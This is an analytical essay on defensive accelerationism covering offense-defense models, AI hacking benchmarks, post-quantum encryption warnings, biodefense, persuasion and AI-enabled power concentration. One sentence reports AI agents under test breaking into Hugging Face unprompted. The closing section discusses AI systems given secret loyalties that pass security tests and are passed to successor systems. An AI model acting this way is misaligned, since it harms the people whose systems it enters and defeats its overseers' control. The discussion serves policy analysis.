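A similar result holds for a land invasion. In a simple example, a border has ten points where an army might attack, and only one division can usefully fight at each. To break through, the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at that point. If each country has one division, the defender must put a tenth of it at each point, while the attacker can send its whole division to one. The attacker loses a fifth of its force and gets the rest through. If each country has two divisions, the attacker can strike two points and get the equivalent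 of 1.2 divisions through. With five each, the defender can put half a division at every point, which is enough to stop the attacker.

In both models, the attackers gain at first because they can exploit gaps. As investment grows, the defenders close nearly all of them. France left such a gap before the Second World War when it did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done noticeably better if both sides had invested twice as much.

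The reversal requires a limited number of places to attack and a defender who wins wherever the two sides are equally strong. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions, but they think defense against drone swarms might. The outcome for software is less certain because programmers keep adding new flaws. Automated tools for finding flaws would have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they could help attackers before they helped defenders. But if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, defenders would benefit sooner. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect ambiguous. In the long run, defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

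This makes it harder to choose which technologies to speed up. A tool that helps attackers more in its first year may not favor them permanently. But better defenses later would not undo the harm to people whose hospital loses its records in the meantime, and nobody can be sure that investment will ever reach the level at which defenders gain the advantage.

How quickly software owners install fixes can determine whether the balance shifts toward defenders at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but someone still has to write a fix and owners have to install it. Suppose owners install only 60 percent of fixes and the rest of the model stays the same. With five units of effort on each side, attackers can expect 3.5 usable flaws instead of 2.5. With ten units, they can expect four instead of none. If owners install half the fixes or fewer, the expected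 number of usable flaws keeps growing as both sides add effort, until both have found every flaw. Better tools for finding flaws would then mostly help attackers, and a d/acc funder might do more good by paying for updates.

Even a real shift toward defense can leave people worse off if it stops halfway. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an invasion. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and do relatively little damage. They do worst in between, when they need large armies to keep the peace and fight large wars if deterrence fails. This warning about arms races does not carry over to pandemics, because making a virus easier to release does not make the resulting disaster smaller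 or shorter.

### Does faster science help defenders?

Clancy uses a simple model to argue that faster science can favor defense even if it produces more offensive technologies than protective ones. New technologies tend to be expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them before small groups do. Most people do not want to harm others, so he expects those who do to belong mainly to small groups. A terrorist who wants to design a virus has to recruit specialists in secret, while a vaccine company can advertise for them. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about one in every thousand American workers, and only states have ever built atomic bombs.

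Let A be the number of technological capabilities that large organizations have in a given year, and suppose it grows at a rate g. Small groups get each capability T years later. They therefore have a = A/(1 + g)^T. A share s of capabilities is useful for protection and a share o for attack. If large organizations do the defending and only small groups attack, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is

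sA/(oa) = (s/o)(1 + g)^T.

This ratio rises with g because a delay of T years holds small groups back by more discoveries when science moves faster.

Clancy then supposes that AI gives small groups immediate access to a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. They now have a + x(A − a). Putting this in place of a, and dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by A, gives

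s / (o[(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]).

The last line of Clancy's derivation has a 1 in place of the final x. This is apparently a misprint, since the formula as printed does not reduce to the earlier one when x is zero.

The table shows the ratio when protective and offensive capabilities are equally common (s = o = 1) and small groups are 20 years behind. These values are illustrations, not estimates.

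| Fraction of the gap that AI closes (x) | Growth of 3 percent a year | Growth of 10 percent a year | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 6.73 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 4.28 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

Without AI, raising growth from 3 to 10 percent nearly quadruples the ratio. If AI closes half the gap, the same acceleration raises it by only about a third. The ratio cannot exceed 1/x, however fast science progresses, because small groups immediately receive at least a fraction x of every advance. Faster science still helps defenders in this model as long as x is below 1, but it helps them much less when AI spreads new capabilities quickly.

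The ratio counts capabilities without weighting them by the damage each can do. A government might have twice as many protective technologies as terrorists have offensive ones and still lack the one that would stop a particular virus. The number of offensive technologies available to small groups also keeps growing, even as the ratio improves. Clancy puts the argument in an appendix because he thinks better science probably has only a small effect on these risks.

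D/acc disputes the assumption that large organizations are the safe ones. In Clancy's example, the atomic bomb was too expensive for small groups, but the government that could afford it destroyed two cities with it. If even one large organization is willing to attack, the delay that holds back small groups offers no protection against it. The attacker has all the offensive capabilities, oA, and the ratio falls to s/o at any rate of growth, so faster science gives defenders no relative advantage.

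Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes a similar assumption about AI companies. He is responding to plans in which people who regard powerful AI as dangerous build it first, so that they have time to do good with it before less careful rivals catch up. One version is openly nationalistic and the other comes from people who worry a great deal about safety, but he argues that both depend on the belief that "we are the good guys." He claims only medium confidence in his position. It requires only that outsiders cannot tell in advance which organizations will stay safe, even if large ones are no worse than small ones.

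Clancy's assumption is more plausible for the danger he studies, terrorism with engineered viruses, than for surveillance or the control of advanced AI. During Covid, large organizations did much of the defending. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, which made the new mRNA vaccines, each employ thousands of people. A state that wants to watch its citizens also has far more money and staff than they do, but in that case the citizens are the ones who need protection.

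The model also poses a problem for d/acc, which favors broad access to technology. If the delay fell from 20 years to five, with 3 percent growth and no help from AI, the ratio would drop from 1.81 to 1.16. A supporter can answer that Clancy leaves small groups out of the defense. If households and local clinics could use protective tools, spreading those tools would make everyone safer. That answer works only if people can spread protective tools without spreading offensive ones.

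### Which technologies may spread?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, should spread widely if they favor defense, but not if they favor offense and could cause a catastrophe. A program that writes convincing scam emails may favor attackers, but it is unlikely to cause mass death, so this rule would not forbid its spread.

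They argue that AI often favors attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a cure for an engineered virus takes longer than releasing the virus, which copies itself in the meantime, and many familiar viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years. Operators may be unable to shut a system down to install a fix, or the company that wrote the software may no longer exist. Repairs can also take a long time. Hackers who switched large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes could cause surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

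Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. The exception makes sense because, when nearly every user has the latest version within days, finding a flaw is almost the same as removing it. Finding a flaw in an old water plant's software, however, may help only the attacker.

They add that an attacker needs to find just one flaw that the defenders overlooked. That is true, but the effort this takes depends on how many flaws the defenders have already found. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a program with ten flaws, if the defender has found five, an attacker needs two units of effort to expect to find one that the defender missed. If the defender has found nine, the attacker needs ten units, enough to search the whole program. The argument is therefore strongest where defenders have found few of the flaws, as in much of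 the infrastructure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Forecasts give some support to the claim that in biology attackers gain first and defenders later catch up. Clancy used a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half generalists with good forecasting records, estimated the risk of various catastrophes. From their estimates he calculated the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, assuming that AI has not already transformed the world. The specialists' figure fits the claim, rising from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, then falling to 0.13 percent. The generalists' figures are much lower and hardly change, at 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 percent. But nobody knows how much of the later fall the forecasters attributed to better defenses.

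The case for pessimism about biology is mostly about cures and applies much less to air filters. Filters work on new viruses as well as old ones, so defenders need no time for research after an attack. An attacker also cannot learn much from a filter about making a virus more dangerous. Under the rule, filters should spread as widely as possible.

Air filters have to be in place before an outbreak. In a hypothetical example, suppose each person who catches a virus infects three others on average, always indoors, and filters prevent 80 percent of infections in the buildings that have them. If half of all buildings have filters and people mix evenly, each case leads to 1.8 others and the outbreak keeps growing. Filters alone would stop it only if more than 83 percent of buildings had them. If masks and tests cut the remaining infections by half, filters in half of all buildings would be enough,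 since each case would lead to only 0.9 others. A tool with almost no offensive use can therefore still fail as a defense if too few people install it.

General-purpose AI is much harder to classify. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that one system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help researchers find new treatments, but similar knowledge could help someone design a harmful biological agent. The paper argues that the effect also depends on how people can access a system, how easily they can modify it, what safeguards it has and where they use it. Communities with poor internet access, for example, may face manipulation by AI without being able to use AI to defend themselves.

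Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the trained parameters of a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Publishing them would let anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model. Browser makers could use this open-weight model to find flaws and send out fixes within days, but attackers could use it against a water plant that will not receive a fix for years. The company cannot publish the parameters for one purpose and withhold them for the other, so it would have to weigh the browser users' gain against the water plant's loss, and the rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose includes no method for doing so.

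A staged release can ease the conflict. OpenAI released GPT-4 first to approved developers, then gradually to others. Corsi and colleagues cite this as a way to observe a system's effects and correct problems early. In Clancy's terms, such a release preserves some of the delay, T, before attackers get the new capability. The delay helps only if operators of vulnerable systems are among the first to get access and have the staff to act on what they learn. Giving early access only to the richest software companies would protect their customers but leave the water plant exposed.

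### Defended from whom?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, doubts that "defensive" is a useful category. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked in an interview with Big Think. He argues that almost anyone can claim to be defending something. Big Think's examples are surveillance, censorship and monopoly control, which their supporters can all present as protection. Weyl does not object to steering technology, and he would rather argue about its direction than its speed.

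Garfinkel and Dafoe's definition is the best reply, because it requires an answer to Weyl's question before anyone can talk about a balance. The claim that a technology is defensive can be true or false only once it specifies whom the technology protects and from what. Air filters protect the people in a building from airborne viruses. A network of street cameras may protect pedestrians from robbers and also protect a government from protesters. Both claims about the cameras can be true, and someone can support the first use but oppose the second.

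Corsi and colleagues instead treat society as a whole as the defended party, calling an application of AI defensive if it makes society safer and offensive if it puts society at greater risk. This definition works well for pandemics, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but badly when the danger is that one part of society will dominate another. A ruler who suppresses an opposition party can claim to be protecting society from disorder, and the definition alone does not show why he is wrong.

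D/acc's requirement of decentralization helps with such cases because it suggests a test. A technology passes if everyone, including the people on the other side of a dispute, could have the same protection without making anyone else less secure. Air filters pass easily, since one person's filter does not endanger anyone else. A government that filtered only its own offices would protect officials and leave the public at risk, but the remedy would be to install more filters. A central surveillance system fails because the people who run it can watch everyone else, and giving each citizen a camera would not give each citizen control of the system.

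Some technologies pass this test but remain controversial. Encryption protects a dissident's messages from the secret police and an extortionist's from detectives. Whether the detectives count as attackers depends on what people think of the law and those who enforce it. Buterin's separate category of information defense allows for such disagreements. Weyl's objection is weak against air filters but strong against tools for fighting misinformation, because people on opposite sides of a war will disagree about whose posts are the attack. A better estimate of what each side spends will not settle that disagreement.

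## Are defenses being built fast enough?

Defenders are inventing good tools quickly but deploying them slowly. AI systems can now repair software flaws as well as find them, yet many fixes never reach the machines that need them. Scientists have promising ways to speed up vaccines and clean indoor air, but few buildings have the new air-cleaning lamps. Corrections on social media work when readers see them, but they usually arrive late.

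### Attacks and repairs in software

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds practice networks on which AI agents attempt entire attacks. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single attempt completed 22 steps, which the researchers estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On a second network, which imitates an industrial control system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of seven steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had captured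 the company network in three of ten attempts.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute estimated that the hacking tasks AI could complete alone were doubling in length about every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. By the spring of 2026, it had shortened that estimate to less than five months. At the newer rate, the tasks would grow more than fivefold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. A water company that updates its software once a year would face much more capable attackers by each update.

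The practice networks make attacks look easier than they are, because nobody watches for intruders and mistakes set off no alarms. But AI agents have attacked real networks too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, without anyone ordering them to.

Open-weight models are less capable at hacking than the best closed ones. In a joint evaluation from July 2026, reported by the Argentine business site iProUP, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking skill, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 still outscored GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model until June.

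This gap gives defenders some time. A company can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model, but nobody can recall published parameters. The scores do not show how long the delay will last, because a difference in percentage points does not convert into months. A low score may also reflect a developer's choice. Moonshot, for example, left advanced offensive skills out of the training data for a later model, Kimi 3.1.

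AI is also getting better at fixing software flaws. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems, and the organizers planted 63 flaws in widely used software. Together, the systems found 54 of them (86 percent) and correctly fixed 43 (68 percent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied fixes for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and fixed 25 percent.

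The competition tested whether machines could write repairs, but someone also has to check each repair, release it and persuade owners to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Software maintainers had had little time to respond, so that share should have fallen since. Still, one model had found flaws much faster than people could fix them. If owners install too few of the fixes, getting better at finding flaws mostly helps attackers.

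Formal verification can rule out whole classes of software flaws, whereas repairs remove flaws one at a time. Programmers write an exact specification of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A small checking program examines every step of the proof. An untrusted AI system can write the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. This suits d/acc because users need to trust only the checker and the specification, not the company that built the AI.

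Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Klein and colleagues (2009) spent about 20 person-years proving some 8,700 lines of code correct for seL4, the core of an operating system. AI could sharply reduce that work, but on Verina, a 2025 benchmark for verified programming, the best general-purpose models produced a complete proof on the first attempt in fewer than 5 percent of tasks. That result is old for such a fast-moving field. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI systems have since solved mathematics problems that stood for a century. Still, a proof cannot show that the programmers specified the right behavior, and it usually assumes that the hardware works.

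Buterin is optimistic about this contest in the long run. In September 2026, according to iProUP, he said he was betting about 90 percent of his net worth on AI helping crypto's defenders more than its attackers. He also says the world needs as much time as it can get to check old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive. The two positions are consistent if defenders are vulnerable now but eventually win.

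Crypto is also a favorable case for Buterin, because many of its programs are short and their owners stand to lose a lot of money if they ignore a flaw. A hospital running a 15-year-old program from a company that no longer exists has neither advantage, so he could win his bet while hospitals remain easy to attack.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Encryption gives defenders an unusual chance to replace a system before anyone breaks it. Most secure communication depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind older methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one large enough, but cryptographers have already prepared post-quantum methods, which use problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. Several of these methods use lattices, repeating grids of points in hundreds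 or thousands of dimensions.

AI has already helped eliminate one post-quantum candidate. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers, working with Mythos Preview, found a better way to recover secret keys from HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was competing to become a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that they shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, before publishing it. The newsletter qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, reports that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication. The scheme had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Nobody had yet adopted it as a standard, so the discovery broke no system in use, which is roughly how defenders would like such discoveries to go.

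On November 30, Anthropic published four more papers, based on work with unreleased Claude models. The main result is a method that a quantum computer could use to solve some of the problems behind two current post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is faster than earlier methods for very large keys, but much slower for keys of the size people use. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that an attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

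An attack can be faster in theory but still useless in practice. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). For a key of size 256, the new attack is far slower, taking 2^512 steps instead of 2^256. The two are about equal when n is 1,024. At 4,096, the new attack takes 2^1728 steps instead of 2^4096, which is far fewer but still too many to carry out.

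The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 cryptographers, examined the work and found that it fell far short of breaking the standards. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the group advised people to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also recommended combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that owners can quickly replace a method that fails. Otherwise, one mathematical discovery could defeat every system that relies on the same problem.

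The mathematics was mostly reassuring, but rumors had already spread. Anthropic had privately shown its results to several cryptographers in November, and on November 26 *Nature* published speculation about a devastating breakthrough. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, stresses that a mathematical advance does not necessarily break an encryption system, and faults commentators for not waiting for the papers. Other critics blamed Anthropic for keeping the results secret for weeks. A private warning gives defenders more time to prepare, but everyone else has to guess how much danger they are in.

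On December 2, the US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which posed a significant threat together with quantum computing. The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the agencies consulted the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but that they expect these AI capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states.

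Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a statement strongly supporting the move to post-quantum standards.

These statements show that AI companies found something serious enough to report and that the government wants faster upgrades, but not that AI has broken the encryption people use every day. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that it has. The agencies did not name the affected systems or say how much an attack would cost. Even with their assurance, the threat could be immediate but narrow, or widespread but several years away.

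It is unclear whether the warnings concern more than Anthropic's published papers. Thezvi says they also stem from unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* notes that the government has not confirmed this. Some indirect evidence supports thezvi's claim. The main published result concerns post-quantum methods, so by itself it would be an odd reason to hurry people into adopting them. Google and Mozilla also announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. They may know of a new weakness or just be acting on the old worry about quantum computers.

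Post-quantum encryption already protects 73 percent of the human internet traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, according to a Cloudflare figure reported by Coin Insider. The figure covers one company's traffic and is weak evidence about equipment that rarely receives updates. The NSA warns that the code that checks whether a device's basic software is genuine may be impossible to replace after purchase. Owners of such devices may have to buy new hardware.

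Governments have set deadlines for much of the rest. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) describes a June executive order that requires the most important US government systems to change how they agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031. For many organizations, that is about five years sooner than before. British guidance asks large organizations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

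These dates matter even if no suitable quantum computer exists until later, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. Later upgrades can't protect those copies. If medical records must stay private for ten years, and a machine that can break the old encryption appears at the end of 2035, every record sent under the old system after 2025 will become readable too soon. An organization that switches at the end of 2030 will have exposed five years of records, and one that switches at the end of 2035 will have exposed ten.

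### Pathogens

The best direct test of whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous biology found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

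Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6 times. AI might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about later models and did not test how much AI helps trained scientists.

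This leaves more time for defense than one would infer from the figures on hacking, but biological defenses take longer to install. One of the most promising is far-ultraviolet light (a wavelength of about 222 nanometers). It damages viruses and bacteria in the air but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that ceiling lamps cut the level in the air by about 98 percent.

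That experiment measured bacteria in a chamber, not infections among people. People also catch diseases at home, on buses and elsewhere without lamps, so the benefit to a whole town could be much smaller. The lamps also produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove. Engineers could install them in many more buildings today, but trials in schools or care homes would give a better estimate of how many infections they prevent.

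Laboratories can find traces of a virus in wastewater before many patients reach a hospital, and several countries expanded such testing during Covid. Most of these programs look for pathogens on a fixed list, which might not include an engineered virus. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could detect an unfamiliar virus, but it costs more, and a rare virus is hard to find among everything else in sewage.

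Earlier warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means a quarter as many people are infected when the response begins. But the warning has to lead to action, and during Covid some governments had weeks of notice and did little with it.

Vaccine developers have shown that they can work much faster than they once did. Regulators in the UK authorized the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days for the next pandemic. But in an uncontrolled outbreak, infections that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so people would still need filters, masks and tests to limit the spread until a vaccine was ready.

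The United States has also reduced its support for fast vaccines. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The fastest Covid vaccines used mRNA, because manufacturers can change the target of an mRNA vaccine by changing its genetic sequence. The cuts took money from a defense that had already worked, although scientists still have the knowledge they gained.

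### Persuasion and false information

Community Notes, which Buterin names as a model of information defense, reduces reposts of the posts it corrects. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed corrections, and compared those that received a note with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without one. Notes reduced reposts by about 46 percent after they appeared, but by only about 11 percent over the whole life of the posts. If both figures are right, roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived.

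The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) analyzed 1.76 million proposed notes and found that more than 90 percent never reached the public. This is partly a strength, because requiring agreement across political lines keeps one faction from controlling the system. But agreement takes longest on divisive questions, where people may most want a correction. In an earlier study, Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that introducing the feature reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suspected that notes came too late. The two studies are compatible, since corrections can work well on the posts that get them and still have little effect across the whole network.

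Meanwhile, AI is making persuasion cheaper and more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

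Volunteers in such experiments agree to have a conversation, while people scrolling through their phones can ignore a chatbot. The results therefore show how persuasive AI can be once it has someone's attention, which may be harder to get outside an experiment. The 2026 study is still more convincing than a survey of opinions, because people gave up something of value when they donated.

AI's ability to persuade can also serve defense. In Costello and colleagues (2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that responded to their specific reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A tool like this could respond at once, while Community Notes has to wait for volunteers. But it would also give its owner influence over what millions of people believe, and the owner could use it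 just as easily to mislead them.

### Who pays, and for what

Buterin has allocated $40 million of his own money to secure hardware, biodefense and cybersecurity, according to iProUP. This is a lot for one donor but less than a tenth of the value of the vaccine projects that the US government cut. The money can make the most difference where a small project produces something that others can copy, such as an open design for a security chip.

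According to a 2024 description by 80,000 Hours, the incubator Entrepreneur First covers participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas, then spends another 12 weeks helping them prepare to raise money from investors. Its option to invest in each company should not count as money already spent on defense. The model also favors products that customers will buy. A company can sell security software to a bank, but it is harder to charge for a wastewater program that protects everyone in a city, including people who pay nothing.

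Governments can fund such public goods or make others pay for defense. The US encryption order does the latter, because its deadline forces agencies to budget for upgrades. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls strong cryptography a priority for both the government and private companies. Because the priority and the deadline are still only promises, the useful measure in 2030 will be how many systems have stopped using the old methods.

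AI companies contribute money, access and technical work. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to defend software, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits pay for Anthropic's own product at Anthropic's prices, so they cost the company less than their stated value. Maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle may need salaries more than another tool for finding flaws. The number of fixes installed would be a better measure of the program's success than the amount of credits.

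The companies also have mixed motives. Selling a model that finds flaws creates demand for a model that repairs them, and a company that warns of dangerous capabilities is also advertising what its own models can do. These motives suggest that someone other than the seller should judge whether customers have become safer, though they don't make the repairs less useful.

### Must defense work everywhere?

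*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the most direct objection to relying on defense. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. They consider a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and powerful systems eventually reach many people, including terrorists. They argue that preventing catastrophe in that world would require defensive technology to work in every relevant field, because good protection against viruses would not save people from a different weapon with no defense against it.

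Deterrence offers little help, because a threat of retaliation does not frighten someone who is willing to die. Defenders would have to block each weapon directly, and keep doing so as new ones appeared. Barnett and Scher expect some technologies, especially biological weapons, to remain much easier to use than to defend against, and they call it reckless to assume otherwise.

Barnett and Scher suggest ways to make the strategy more workable. Governments could control the supply of dangerous materials, and companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' orders. They also raise the possibility of AI surveillance systems whose memories operators would erase, so that the systems could catch an attack without building up files on everyone. These measures would need much more government involvement than the lightly regulated world Barnett and Scher began with. Supporters of d/acc would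 also want proof that the operators had erased the memories.

The objection is strong against the claim that defense alone can make advanced AI safe, but much weaker against building defenses. Barnett and Scher concede that the approach may avoid some risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineered viruses carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and cyberattacks carry an independent 0.5 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 years is about 36 percent. Perfect cyber defense would cut it to 26 percent, even without any progress against viruses. The remaining risk would still be alarming, but the reduction would be very valuable.

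This calculation assumes that blocking one kind of attack does not encourage another. This is reasonable for natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, which do not seek out weak points. It is less reasonable for a terrorist group that can change its plans, and much less so for a superintelligent AI that has turned against people and can search every field for the weakest defense. Partial protection therefore helps least against such an AI, which is Barnett and Scher's greatest worry.

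Partial defense can also give people more time to prepare. If better security delays the theft of an AI model by two years, governments have two more years to negotiate and researchers have two more years to learn how to control such systems. Barnett and Scher's own plan would need time too, because countries would have to agree on a halt and build the means to enforce it. But defenses could also make people feel safe enough to postpone that work, which would waste the delay.

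## How does d/acc judge technologies that concentrate power?

Supporters of d/acc consider a technology dangerous if it gives a small group control that others cannot contest, even when the group means well. They therefore ask whether other people could still refuse to cooperate with the group, copy its technology or leave for a rival.

### How a lead turns into control

The process can start with an ordinary business advantage. A company with twice as many customers as its rival can spread the cost of developing software over twice as many people, which leaves more money for the next version. In *Balance of Power*, Buterin (2025) considers what happens when a party with double the resources makes more than double the progress. In the first year, the larger party might go from having 2 times its rival's resources to only 2.02 times. But if each party's growth rate keeps rising in proportion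 to its size, the ratio reaches three to one after 25 years, six to one after 40 and eleven to one after 45.

Rivals can limit a leader's advantage by learning from it. Engineers change jobs, spies steal designs, and competitors take products apart. Buterin calls this diffusion. Suppose the leader's own efforts make it grow faster than its rival by g a year, while diffusion lets the rival close a fraction d of the gap each year. If g and d stay constant, the ratio of the leader's size to the rival's settles at 1 + g/d. With g at 10 percentage points and d at 10 percent, the leader ends up twice as large as the rival. If d falls to 2 percent, the leader ends up six times as large, even though g is unchanged. Economies of scale widen the gap further because they make g rise with the lead, and the ratio may then never settle.

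Even a very large lead does not let the leader rule other people as long as the leader needs their help. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A plot is also harder to hide the more people it needs. If it needs 100 officers and each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6 percent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77 percent.

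*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines this danger. In its most direct scenario, a head of state or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer has to persuade anyone to join him. A law could require the systems to refuse illegal orders, but someone would have to make sure the engineers had built them that way.

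An AI developer could instead give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. If AI systems design their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so the plotters would need few accomplices among the engineers. A small group inside an AI company or a government could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers, while everyone else had weaker systems.

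Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the best ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted system could not control an entire army. No coup of this kind has happened, and most of these scenarios require AI that can do soldiers' or officials' jobs reliably. But if a government waited until its army was fully automated, there might be nobody left who could refuse an order.

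A company's lead can also compound faster in AI than in other technologies, because the company can use its best system to help design the next one. It can also keep the workings of both secret. Buyers could once open a machine and learn to build their own, but companies can now rent out software that customers can't inspect, change or keep. Buterin concludes that although ideas may spread more widely than they used to, control over technology spreads less.

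### Why insecurity helps a protector stay in power

People may also hand over control willingly. Where attack is easy, they have good reason to accept a protector, who has little reason to leave while the danger lasts. Buterin cites the dictators of ancient Rome as an example of limited emergency power, because they held great authority during a crisis and gave it up afterward. But Julius Caesar later became dictator for life, and a government guarding against engineered viruses might never be able to declare the emergency over.

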